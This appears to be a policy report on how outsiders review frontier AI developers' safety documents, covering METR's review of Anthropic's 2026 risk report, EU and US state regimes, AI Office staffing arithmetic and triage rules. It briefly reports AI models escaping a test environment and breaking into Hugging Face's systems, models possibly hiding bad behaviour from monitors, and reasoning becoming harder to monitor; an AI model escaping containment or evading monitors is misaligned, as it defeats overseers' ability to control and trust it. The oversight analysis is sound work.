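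Several later claims depend on this one. Anthropic often reasons that it looked for some kind of bad behaviour and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. A careful reader can see this dependence in the text, and Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities first among the section's limitations. But to find out whether the monitoring would catch a model misbehaving, a reviewer needs the monitoring data or the chance to test the monitors.

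Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's work on the November review at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, with about fifteen interviews. That comes to around six person-months, or roughly 1,000 hours, compared with four person-months for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

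METR saw figures on Anthropic's training runs, computing power and staffing, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for a future model. But it did not get unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). So METR could reanalyse the company's test scores but could not freely run its own tests on Model 2.

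The main measurement used an index that combines many test scores into one number for each model. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

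In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone with only the public models could still claim that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks that explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence to confirm an existing view.

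### From "not yet" to a threshold met

Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at roughly double the rate of progress before AI assistance. The company changed this threshold after its February risk report, so the August report uses a slightly different one.

In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code going into its products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported, but that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below twofold, though it conceded that the speedup might be greater than that. The company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

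METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

On November 5, METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, based on her reading of METR's assessment and the company's policy.

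The difference between "plausible" and "already" depends partly on what counts as AI's contribution. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress had exactly doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without that extra help would have run at 1.2 times its old rate. AI would then have multiplied progress by about 1.7, which is below the threshold. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. METR's range for the overall acceleration, from about 1.3 to 3, allows either answer.

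Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report had been wrong about the July models.

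The filing came five days after METR's review, which suggests that the review had some influence but doesn't prove it, since the company was also answering to securities regulators and had newer internal data. The company's public claim in August was technically correct, but in under three months the company replaced it with a much more worrying one, after METR had identified the weak point.

### What METR could not publish

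Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November assessment, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration, but readers cannot check why. The press mostly repeated METR's conclusion. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, says in its description that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the staff involved shared that judgement.

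METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety concern, because a competitor who learned how Anthropic had sped up its research might do the same. But a company would also want to withhold this information for purely commercial reasons, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

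METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But some of the redacted material was hard to describe without giving it away. Much of it also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Another qualified team might read the same evidence differently, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

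Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought the investigation was worth accepting them. He also supported a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. A subpoena would give the evidence to people with legal power over the company, though they would still need someone able to interpret it.

METR also depends on Anthropic's good faith because a false answer to a question about training would be hard to detect from outside. In the pilot, METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into each model. Several items on its checklist asked only whether Anthropic *knew* of a problem, so an honest company with poor records could give a reassuring answer.

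Anthropic has sometimes had more control over METR's text than a veto would give it. For its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model before release. METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR states that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold, though a customer who sees an outside evaluator's name in a system card might easily assume that it was.

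The terms improved in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic had engaged the October reviewers before the announcement, and they expected different terms to govern future work.

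Anthropic decides whether METR gets any of this access. Bank examiners can demand records by law, but METR would have no obvious recourse if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical review. Anthropic's own oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report.

### Too few reviewers

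METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research. Neither covered the section on chemical and biological weapons or the contractor chats that had run without bioweapon filters.

If a deep review of each of the three subjects took 1,000 hours, a full report would take 3,000. At two to four reports a year, one company would need 6,000 to 12,000 hours of review, or about three to six full-time reviewers. Five companies would need 15 to 30. The cost would be trivial for the industry, but each reviewer would need to understand frontier AI research well enough to question the people doing it. Most people who can do that already work for a developer. The reviews would also require expertise in biological weapons, which is a separate skill.

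In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay of a few weeks could easily push a finding past a model's release, when it would be much less useful.

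Four assessors can share the work, and where their scopes overlap, one may catch what another misses. If each examines a different subject, OpenAI gets broader coverage but no second opinion. METR is on both companies' lists of assessors, so the same small group now has to keep up with two of the fastest-moving AI developers.

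## Government offices that receive AI safety documents

METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it, but a government office can be in a stronger position because a company that withholds a required document is breaking the law. The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable AI models to write safety documents, and New York will from January 1, 2027. Of the three, only the EU has an office that can demand the evidence behind a document and test the model.

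### What developers must write and send

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for developers' staff, the strictest rules apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

Most of these companies follow the code of practice. A signatory sends the AI Office a framework describing how it manages severe risks. For each new model, it also sends a model report, which covers the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the code allows a short delay in some cases. The company must update the report if its reasoning no longer holds,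 and at least every six months for its most capable models. The public is entitled to a summary at most.

Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for a major disruption to infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to health or property. They then send further reports at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, so one incident can produce many documents. Companies that have not signed the code, such as Meta, must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions.

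California's law, SB 53, relies more on publication. It applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 operations on a model, and they must publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. No official has to review either document.

Developers have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they have 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority. Usually every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because outsiders cannot test such models, but they cover only the company's own assessments, and the law gives the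 office no power to test a model or block its release. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies this large.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that weakened it and brought it close to California's law. Kodama and Chen note two remaining differences: New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to write more detailed frameworks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports. The office can write rules and charge developers for its costs, much as the FDA charges drug companies.

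| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Sent to government | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports, company disclosures |
| Published | Summaries, where needed | Framework, report with each new model | Framework, report with each new model |
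| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the recipient test a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, evaluate a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). The office can also hire outside experts to evaluate a model, and the evaluation may include access to source code (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). In the worst cases, the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the European market.

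In principle, the office could therefore do the kind of re-analysis that the FDA does. But companies do not need its approval before they sell a product, as they do with the FDA. A developer can release a model on the day it sends its report, and the office then has to find a problem and build a case.

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of 3 percent of that revenue would be $1.5 billion. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a company can be fined for refusing a request for information even if nothing is wrong with its model.

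### What the figure of 36 people counts

Days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would use them had 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes her as saying that most of the unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The 36 people are very probably this safety unit, counted at another date or without some temporary staff.

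The unit has found it hard to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at low rates, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than a million dollars. At the time the office had no lead scientific adviser, a post it has since filled. According to Nair at the news site Forkast, the office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff in the summer of 2026, but these included lawyers and operations staff as well as technology specialists.

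### The first requests for information

On August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, thought the requests' title, "Simple request for information", understated how much the office was asking for. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he says companies whose models pose systemic risks got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks. Before August, in his experience, the office had been very cooperative.

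The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and equipment used to run it, Virkkunen told Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

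Signatories should already have covered much of this in their frameworks and model reports. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. She did not name the companies that received requests. If a recipient doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

No finding or fine from the August requests had become public by early December. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. These questions are more specific than the ones Virkkunen described in August. This suggests that the office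 is following events closely, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well it checks the answers.

### Complaints about pace and resources

Much of the criticism began with an accident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the accident from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

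*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) collected further complaints in October. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI rules, but the critics included Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. The New York Times reported that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. More staff would not settle whether the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in, which the newspaper found was legally unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

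The Commission has answered only indirectly. Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies. In September von der Leyen said she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Neither explained how roughly 40 people could check the documents those developers send.

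Some critics worry more about the information and tools staff have than about the number of staff. In November, several policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent EU leaders an open letter. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a model used.

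Martino Lena points out that test scores depend partly on developers' judgement. When OpenAI tested what its model GPT-6 Astra could do, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success. This assumes the model could have done the task, which may overstate the danger but is defensible. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for the same behaviour. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make such choices, and to require developers to explain each choice. Reviewers could then compare companies more quickly, although they would have more to read.

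### How many model reports the unit could review

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. Thirty-six people work 432 person-months a year, so at that rate they could review the arguments in 108 documents a year if they did nothing else. A realistic number is far lower.

The number of developers is the easiest part to estimate. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Adding Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and a couple of Chinese companies brings the total to about ten.

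There is no official count of model reports, so release schedules are the best guide to their number. Anthropic published nine system cards in under six months. But one report can cover several models, and a model that is no riskier than the last needs less new analysis. If the three busiest developers each send eight reports a year and the other seven send three each, the total is 45. If each developer writes one of its reports largely from scratch, the other 35 are updates.

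DeepMind's safety case covered one type of risk. The code covers four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. At four person-months each, a full report would take 16. A second round, in which the company answers objections and the reviewers check its answers, might add four more. An update might take a quarter of the total, or five person-months. The year's work would be:

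(10 × 20) + (35 × 5) = 375 person-months

After holidays, illness and training, each person has about ten working months a year. The safety unit also has to handle incident reports, requests for information, its own model tests, complaints and advice on the rules. If a third of its time is left for model reports:

36 × 10 ÷ 3 = 120 person-months

This covers 32 percent of the work. It would be enough for six full reports and no updates, compared with 108 reviews in the simple calculation.

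Most of these inputs are guesses, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| | Light load | Middle estimate | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Full reports a year | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Updates a year | 20 | 35 | 60 |
| Person-months per full report | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Person-months per update | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Share of staff time for reports | One half | One third | One quarter |
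| Person-months needed | 104 | 375 | 720 |
| Person-months available | 180 | 120 | 90 |
| Share of the work covered | All | 32 percent | 12.5 percent |

Under the light load, the unit could review every argument and have time left to rerun some of the tests. This is plausible because reviewers who already know a company's methods should need less time than the outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case. But the estimates cover only argument review, and METR's re-analysis of a single subject at Anthropic took about six person-months.

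Totals also don't show differences in skill. A unit that is strong in cybersecurity may be able to check the chapters on cyberattacks but have few people who can check those on biological weapons. If four of the 36 people understood biological weapons, they would have about 13 person-months a year for this work. If checking those chapters took five person-months per full report, including the second round, they could finish the chapters for two reports a year and part of the work for a third.

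Under the middle estimate, reviewing everything would take about 113 people. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would be enough if the number of reports stayed the same, but the number of models and the length of the documents have both been growing.

### Reviews that finish after the next release

At 20 person-months per full report, five people working only on the review would need four months. At its recent pace, Anthropic would publish five or six more system cards in that time. Ten people could finish in two months, but this would occupy more than a quarter of the unit's staff, and the company would still need time to answer questions.

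Since the model report can arrive on the day of release, customers will usually have the model before the reviewers have read much about it. The outside evaluators that developers engage under the code get access earlier. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, although a developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The developer chooses these evaluators, so the office partly depends on people it did not select.

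A late review by the AI Office is still more useful than a late one by METR, because the office can order changes to a model that is already on sale. Ordering changes is more awkward after a delay, though, since businesses may have built products on the model by then. If the developer has replaced the model, the reviewers must also work out which of their objections apply to the new one.

### Requests from legislators

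On November 27, 2026, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report, including the evidence missing from the public version. Parliamentary committees can order people in Britain to hand over documents but have little power over a company abroad. In 2018, one committee wanted internal documents from Facebook, whose chief executive had refused to testify. When it learned that an American businessman with copies was visiting London, it sent a parliamentary official to make him hand them over. Anthropic has an office in London, so it might find a formal order harder to ignore than Facebook's chief executive did.

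If the committee got the report, it would need outside experts to interpret it. Committees normally publish the evidence they receive, but they can keep it private, and Anthropic could ask for that on the same grounds it gave for the redactions.

### Hungary's plan for teams inside developers

In October 2026 the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of experts from the EU. The team would join developers while they were still building and testing a model, and would assess the risks itself. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, it could slow or stop work on a model it judged too dangerous.

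Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea again on December 1 before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for independent experts to take part in development and testing. But Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that governments should take this over.

The plan would deal with the timing problem because the team would see the evidence before release instead of waiting for a report. The team would also have the power to act, which METR's staff at Anthropic lack. But its members would face the same risk of capture as bank examiners.

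Placing five experts at each of ten developers would also take 50 people, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. The EU would probably have to change the law too, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before release. Most of the developers are American, so the team would need their consent or a credible threat to keep their models out of Europe.

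## Choosing what to read closely

By the middle estimate, the safety unit of the EU's AI Office has time for about a third of the review work that developers' reports would create. An overseer in that position needs triage, a rule for deciding which documents, or parts of them, get close review. Developers will eventually work out the rule, so the overseer must also consider how they could exploit it.

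| Rule | What the overseer saves | What slips through | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject incomplete files | Work on files that could not pass | False statements under the right headings | Fill every heading with general text |
| Rank by possible harm | Time on low-risk models | Dangers nobody expected | Rate its own model as low-risk |
| Read only what changed | Rereading of repeated text | Old arguments that no longer fit the model | Make a big change in small steps |
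| Audit at random | Most of the reviews | Everything outside the sample | Gamble on escaping the draw |
| Start with the key claims | Pages that don't affect the conclusion | Risks the developer left out | Leave an important assumption unstated |
| Set templates and page limits | Searching and reading time | Facts with no heading or no room | Move awkward material to an appendix |
| Wait for an incident or a tip | Nearly all routine review | Harm that comes without warning | Define "incident" narrowly and tell few staff |

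### How the rules would work for AI

Rejecting incomplete files takes little work, and it would have stopped the unfinished Nimrod safety case. The FDA's refusal to file works because the drug stays off the market in the meantime. But a model report can reach the AI Office on the day of release, so sending it back would leave the model on sale with even less documentation. The office would probably have to treat an incomplete report as a missing one and fine the company for it.

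Ranking by possible harm is like how banks sort their models into tiers, and it fails in the same way if the company does the rating. The EU code lets a developer skip outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, which gives the developer a reason to find the two similar. An overseer can rank by facts that are harder to distort, such as how much computing power went into a model and how many people use it. These measures are crude, though, and even an honest ranking can be wrong, as it was for JPMorgan's examiners.

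Reading only the changes works well for documents that repeat much of their text from one version to the next, and software can find the changed words in seconds. But this method can miss statements that have become false without being reworded. Suppose a developer writes in March that staff would notice sabotage because they check every line of code the model produces. By September the model writes ten times as much code and nobody could check it all, but the sentence is still there and the comparison skips it. Reading the full document at fixed intervals would help, though the SEC's three-year cycle would be far too slow for models that last a few months.

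To start with the key claims, a reviewer works backwards from the conclusion and asks, for each supporting claim, whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. In Anthropic's August report, several claims about misalignment depend on the models being unable to hide bad behaviour, so an error there would matter much more than an error in a claim that supports nothing else. Someone first has to spend time working out which claims depend on which, as three researchers did for GPT-5's system card. Starting with the key claims also does little to reveal omissions. Having to write their own description of the system helped DeepMind's outside reviewers notice that the company had not described it properly.

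Waiting for an incident or a tip takes the least work, and it is roughly how the FTC enforces privacy notices. A whistleblower can also report things that don't appear in any document. California's SB 53 protects some employees who do so, but the employee has to know about the problem and be willing to speak. An incident only helps if the overseer hears of it promptly, and late notice was one complaint about the Hugging Face break-in.

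### The arithmetic of random audits

Tax authorities cannot examine every return, so they rely partly on the fear of an audit. The same reasoning applies to safety documents. Let p be the share of documents that get a close review and d the probability that a close review catches a false claim. The chance of detection is p × d. If F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the false claim, a company that cares only about money will be honest when:

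p × d × F > G

Suppose an office reviews one document in five and catches half the false claims in the documents it reviews. The chance of detection is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. If a false claim is worth $50 million to the company, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter it. The largest EU fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue is $1.5 billion, which would be enough.

But a false claim could easily be worth more than the expected penalty. If it lets the company release a model three months early and earn an extra $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to outweigh that gain at a 10 percent chance of detection. Reviewing every document would not be enough if reviewers caught only half of the false claims, because the expected value of a $1.5 billion penalty would then be $750 million. The office would have to review everything and catch more than two-thirds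 of the false claims. In California, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a 10 percent chance of detection makes the expected fine at most $100,000.

Lawsuits and a damaged reputation add to the penalty, so these figures probably understate the deterrent. But the threat of a fine doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and Anthropic's first answer to METR about training Opus 4 seems to have been one.

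Random audits suit a tax authority because it has millions of taxpayers and can recover most of what it loses. If it audits 1 percent of a million returns, it will miss most of the cheats. But those 10,000 audits give it a good estimate of how common cheating is, and it can collect the unpaid tax and audit other people next year.

Suppose five AI developers each send one report, and one of the reports contains a false claim that could lead to a catastrophe. An office that picks one report at random has a 10 percent chance of catching the claim. If the company repeats the claim in ten reports, the office has about a 65 percent chance of catching it at least once, but the catastrophe may happen after the second report. No fine could reverse the catastrophe, and the damage might exceed everything the company owns.

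The office would also save little by skipping four of the five. At 20 person-months for a full report, it would save 80 person-months, or $1.2 million if a person-month costs $15,000, which is tiny compared with the harm at stake. With so few developers, it makes more sense to review something from every one.

Random selection is more useful within a document, where there are more items to choose from. The GPT-5 card contained 74 safety claims. If ten of them had poor evidence, a reviewer who checked 15 at random would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. The developer could not know in advance which claims would be checked, so it would need good records for all of them. But if only one claim were badly wrong, the reviewer would have a 20 percent chance of finding it, so the reviewer should always check the most important claims.

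### Page limits for environmental reviews

Overseers can also try to reduce how much they receive. The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they fund or permit. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, which can be very long.

Federal rules had long limited the text of these statements to under 150 pages, or 300 for unusual or complex projects, but agencies often exceeded the limits. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements, which averaged 661 pages. Only 27 percent had 300 pages or fewer. These counts included some material exempt from the limits, such as summaries and lists of contributors. When the council excluded this material for 2018, about half the statements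 met the 300-page limit. Appendices, which were also exempt, averaged another 1,042 pages, but a few very long ones raised the average, and the median was 423.

In 2023 Congress put the limits, which still exclude citations and appendices, into law (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The best evidence so far on how the length of statements has changed since is *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), an analysis of energy projects for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental nonprofit. Counting 500 words as a page, the average length fell from 317 pages to 269 and the median from 260 to 212. These figures are not comparable with the council's, which counted printed pages and covered every kind of project. Even after the law, 35 percent of statements had more than 300 pages.

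That is a drop of about 15 percent in the average, and the law may not have caused all of it. Impact statements take years, so agencies had probably started many of the later ones before Congress acted. Shorter reviews called environmental assessments, which have a 75-page limit, hardly changed in length, probably because most already met the limit.

The analysis does not cover appendices, so some of the missing pages may simply have moved there. *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*, by the consultancy ICF, predicted that agencies would probably shift long technical analyses to appendices and turn the main document into an extended summary. The federal ocean energy bureau (BOEM) did something similar in its 2024 review of wind power off New York and New Jersey. Its *New York Bight Final Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement (Final PEIS)* puts the assessment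 of resources facing moderate or lower impacts in Appendix F. This could be a way around the limit, or it could just be good editing that leaves the main volume for the most serious effects.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews other agencies' environmental impact statements, has also tried to limit the reading. According to National Law Review, it told its reviewers to concentrate on the EPA's own legal responsibilities and proposed hard page limits for the reviews it writes.

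A similar limit would not help an AI overseer much. Cutting 15 percent from Anthropic's 186-page August report would remove 28 pages and save a reader less than an hour and a half. An argument review can take 600 hours, most of it spent thinking about the evidence and looking for what is missing. If the cut removed the details of a test, the review could take longer, because the reviewer would have to ask for them.

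### Templates and a list of judgement calls

A fixed template is probably more useful than a page limit. Zapatka and Landau found that US agencies discuss a project's effect on the view under "Visual Resources", "Aesthetics", "Scenic Resources" and other headings, which makes it hard to compare reviews or search thousands of them. AI developers also organise their documents differently from one another. With common headings, a reviewer could easily compare five companies' answers to the same question. But developers may then leave out anything that fits no heading. A template written in 2025 would probably have had no place for Anthropic's decision to make its model secretly worse at AI research.

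Martino Lena wants the EU's template to cover choices as well as results. Under her proposal, the AI Office would list the steps at which a developer must make a judgement that science alone cannot settle. The list could follow the stages already in the code of practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. At each step, the developer would state its decision and the principle behind it, but the office would not tell it what to choose.

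One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra after finding that its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's good alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Another company might have delayed the release. Readers now have to find such a decision in the middle of a long card and recognise it as one. With a common list, the office could see how every developer had handled the same problem and ask any developer whose answer was unusual to explain it.

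This would make triage faster, but it relies on companies differing. If all five made the same lax choice, none would stand out. Companies could also move towards whichever published answer attracted the fewest questions.

### The cap on arXiv submissions

An overseer could also limit how many documents each author sends. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, did this on October 1, 2026. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. The site received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the cap, reports that these submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

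AI tools have made papers much quicker to produce, and some authors split one study into several thin papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and using up moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks. The site had already restricted review articles, required new authors to get an endorsement and threatened one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work. It now limits each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once.

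Submissions still rose despite the author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, 4 percent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Doubling in two years works out at about 3 percent a month, so the cap had no visible effect on the trend. But one month is too little to judge by, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

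If the site enforced the cap fully, those 42,152 papers came from at least 21,000 submitters. Limiting the most frequent submitters cannot do much to slow growth spread across that many people. The cap is also easy to evade because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

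The total may be the wrong measure, though, because the cap was mainly meant to share moderators' time more fairly, and it could be doing that even as submissions rise. Avasthi (2026) objects to that purpose, arguing that the site has tied the amount of science that enters the record to volunteers' available hours. She also points out that rejected papers count towards an author's limit of two. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while the site improves its moderation.

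A cap would suit AI safety documents even less. Five developers can't flood an office the way 21,000 submitters can. The EU code also already lets one report cover several models, so a developer limited to two reports a year could cover six models in each, and reviewers would have just as much to check.

### Dividing the work by risk and expertise

Triage also involves deciding who reads each part. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine US auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, radio equipment and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when the possible harm to outsiders was high, the risk was poorly understood, claims were expensive to check and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private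 auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check only the auditors.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, could audit a company's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. They also suggest keeping a pool of auditors and appointing firms according to their expertise. An office with only a few specialists in biological weapons could then send the chapter on those weapons to a firm with that expertise. A firm appointed by the office also has less reason to please the developer than one the developer chose.

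The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison gives it limited support because Stein and colleagues looked at who audits each industry and did not measure how well the audits work. They also think a large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, several times as many as work in the AI Office's safety unit.

### Forty hours with one risk report

Suppose a reviewer has one working week to review Anthropic's August 2026 report and has no private data. Reading all 186 pages at three minutes a page takes a little over nine hours, so the reviewer can read every page, but deciding how to use the rest of the week is harder.

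| Hours | What to read | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The whole report, once | A list of redactions, with the reason for each and the conclusions it affects |
| 12 | In the misalignment section, the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, its evidence and the section's limitations | Results of trials in which staff planted bad behaviour for the monitors to catch, including the misses |
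| 8 | In the section on automated research, the statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, and the February version of the threshold | The company's central estimate, its range and the figures behind it |
| 5 | In Section 4, the disclosure that filters against biological weapons had not run on contractor chats | The results of running the filters on the stored chats, and when staff first noticed the gap |
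| 2 | Two claims picked at random from the other chapters | The raw test results for both |

The remaining four hours are for writing the requests. The reviewer should return to only a small part of the long misalignment section. The claim about covert capabilities gets the most time because so many other claims depend on it. The research claim gets eight hours because it is close to a threshold, where a small error could change the answer, and because Anthropic had changed the threshold since February. Neither of those reasons would have led anyone to the contractor chats, so the plan starts with a full reading.

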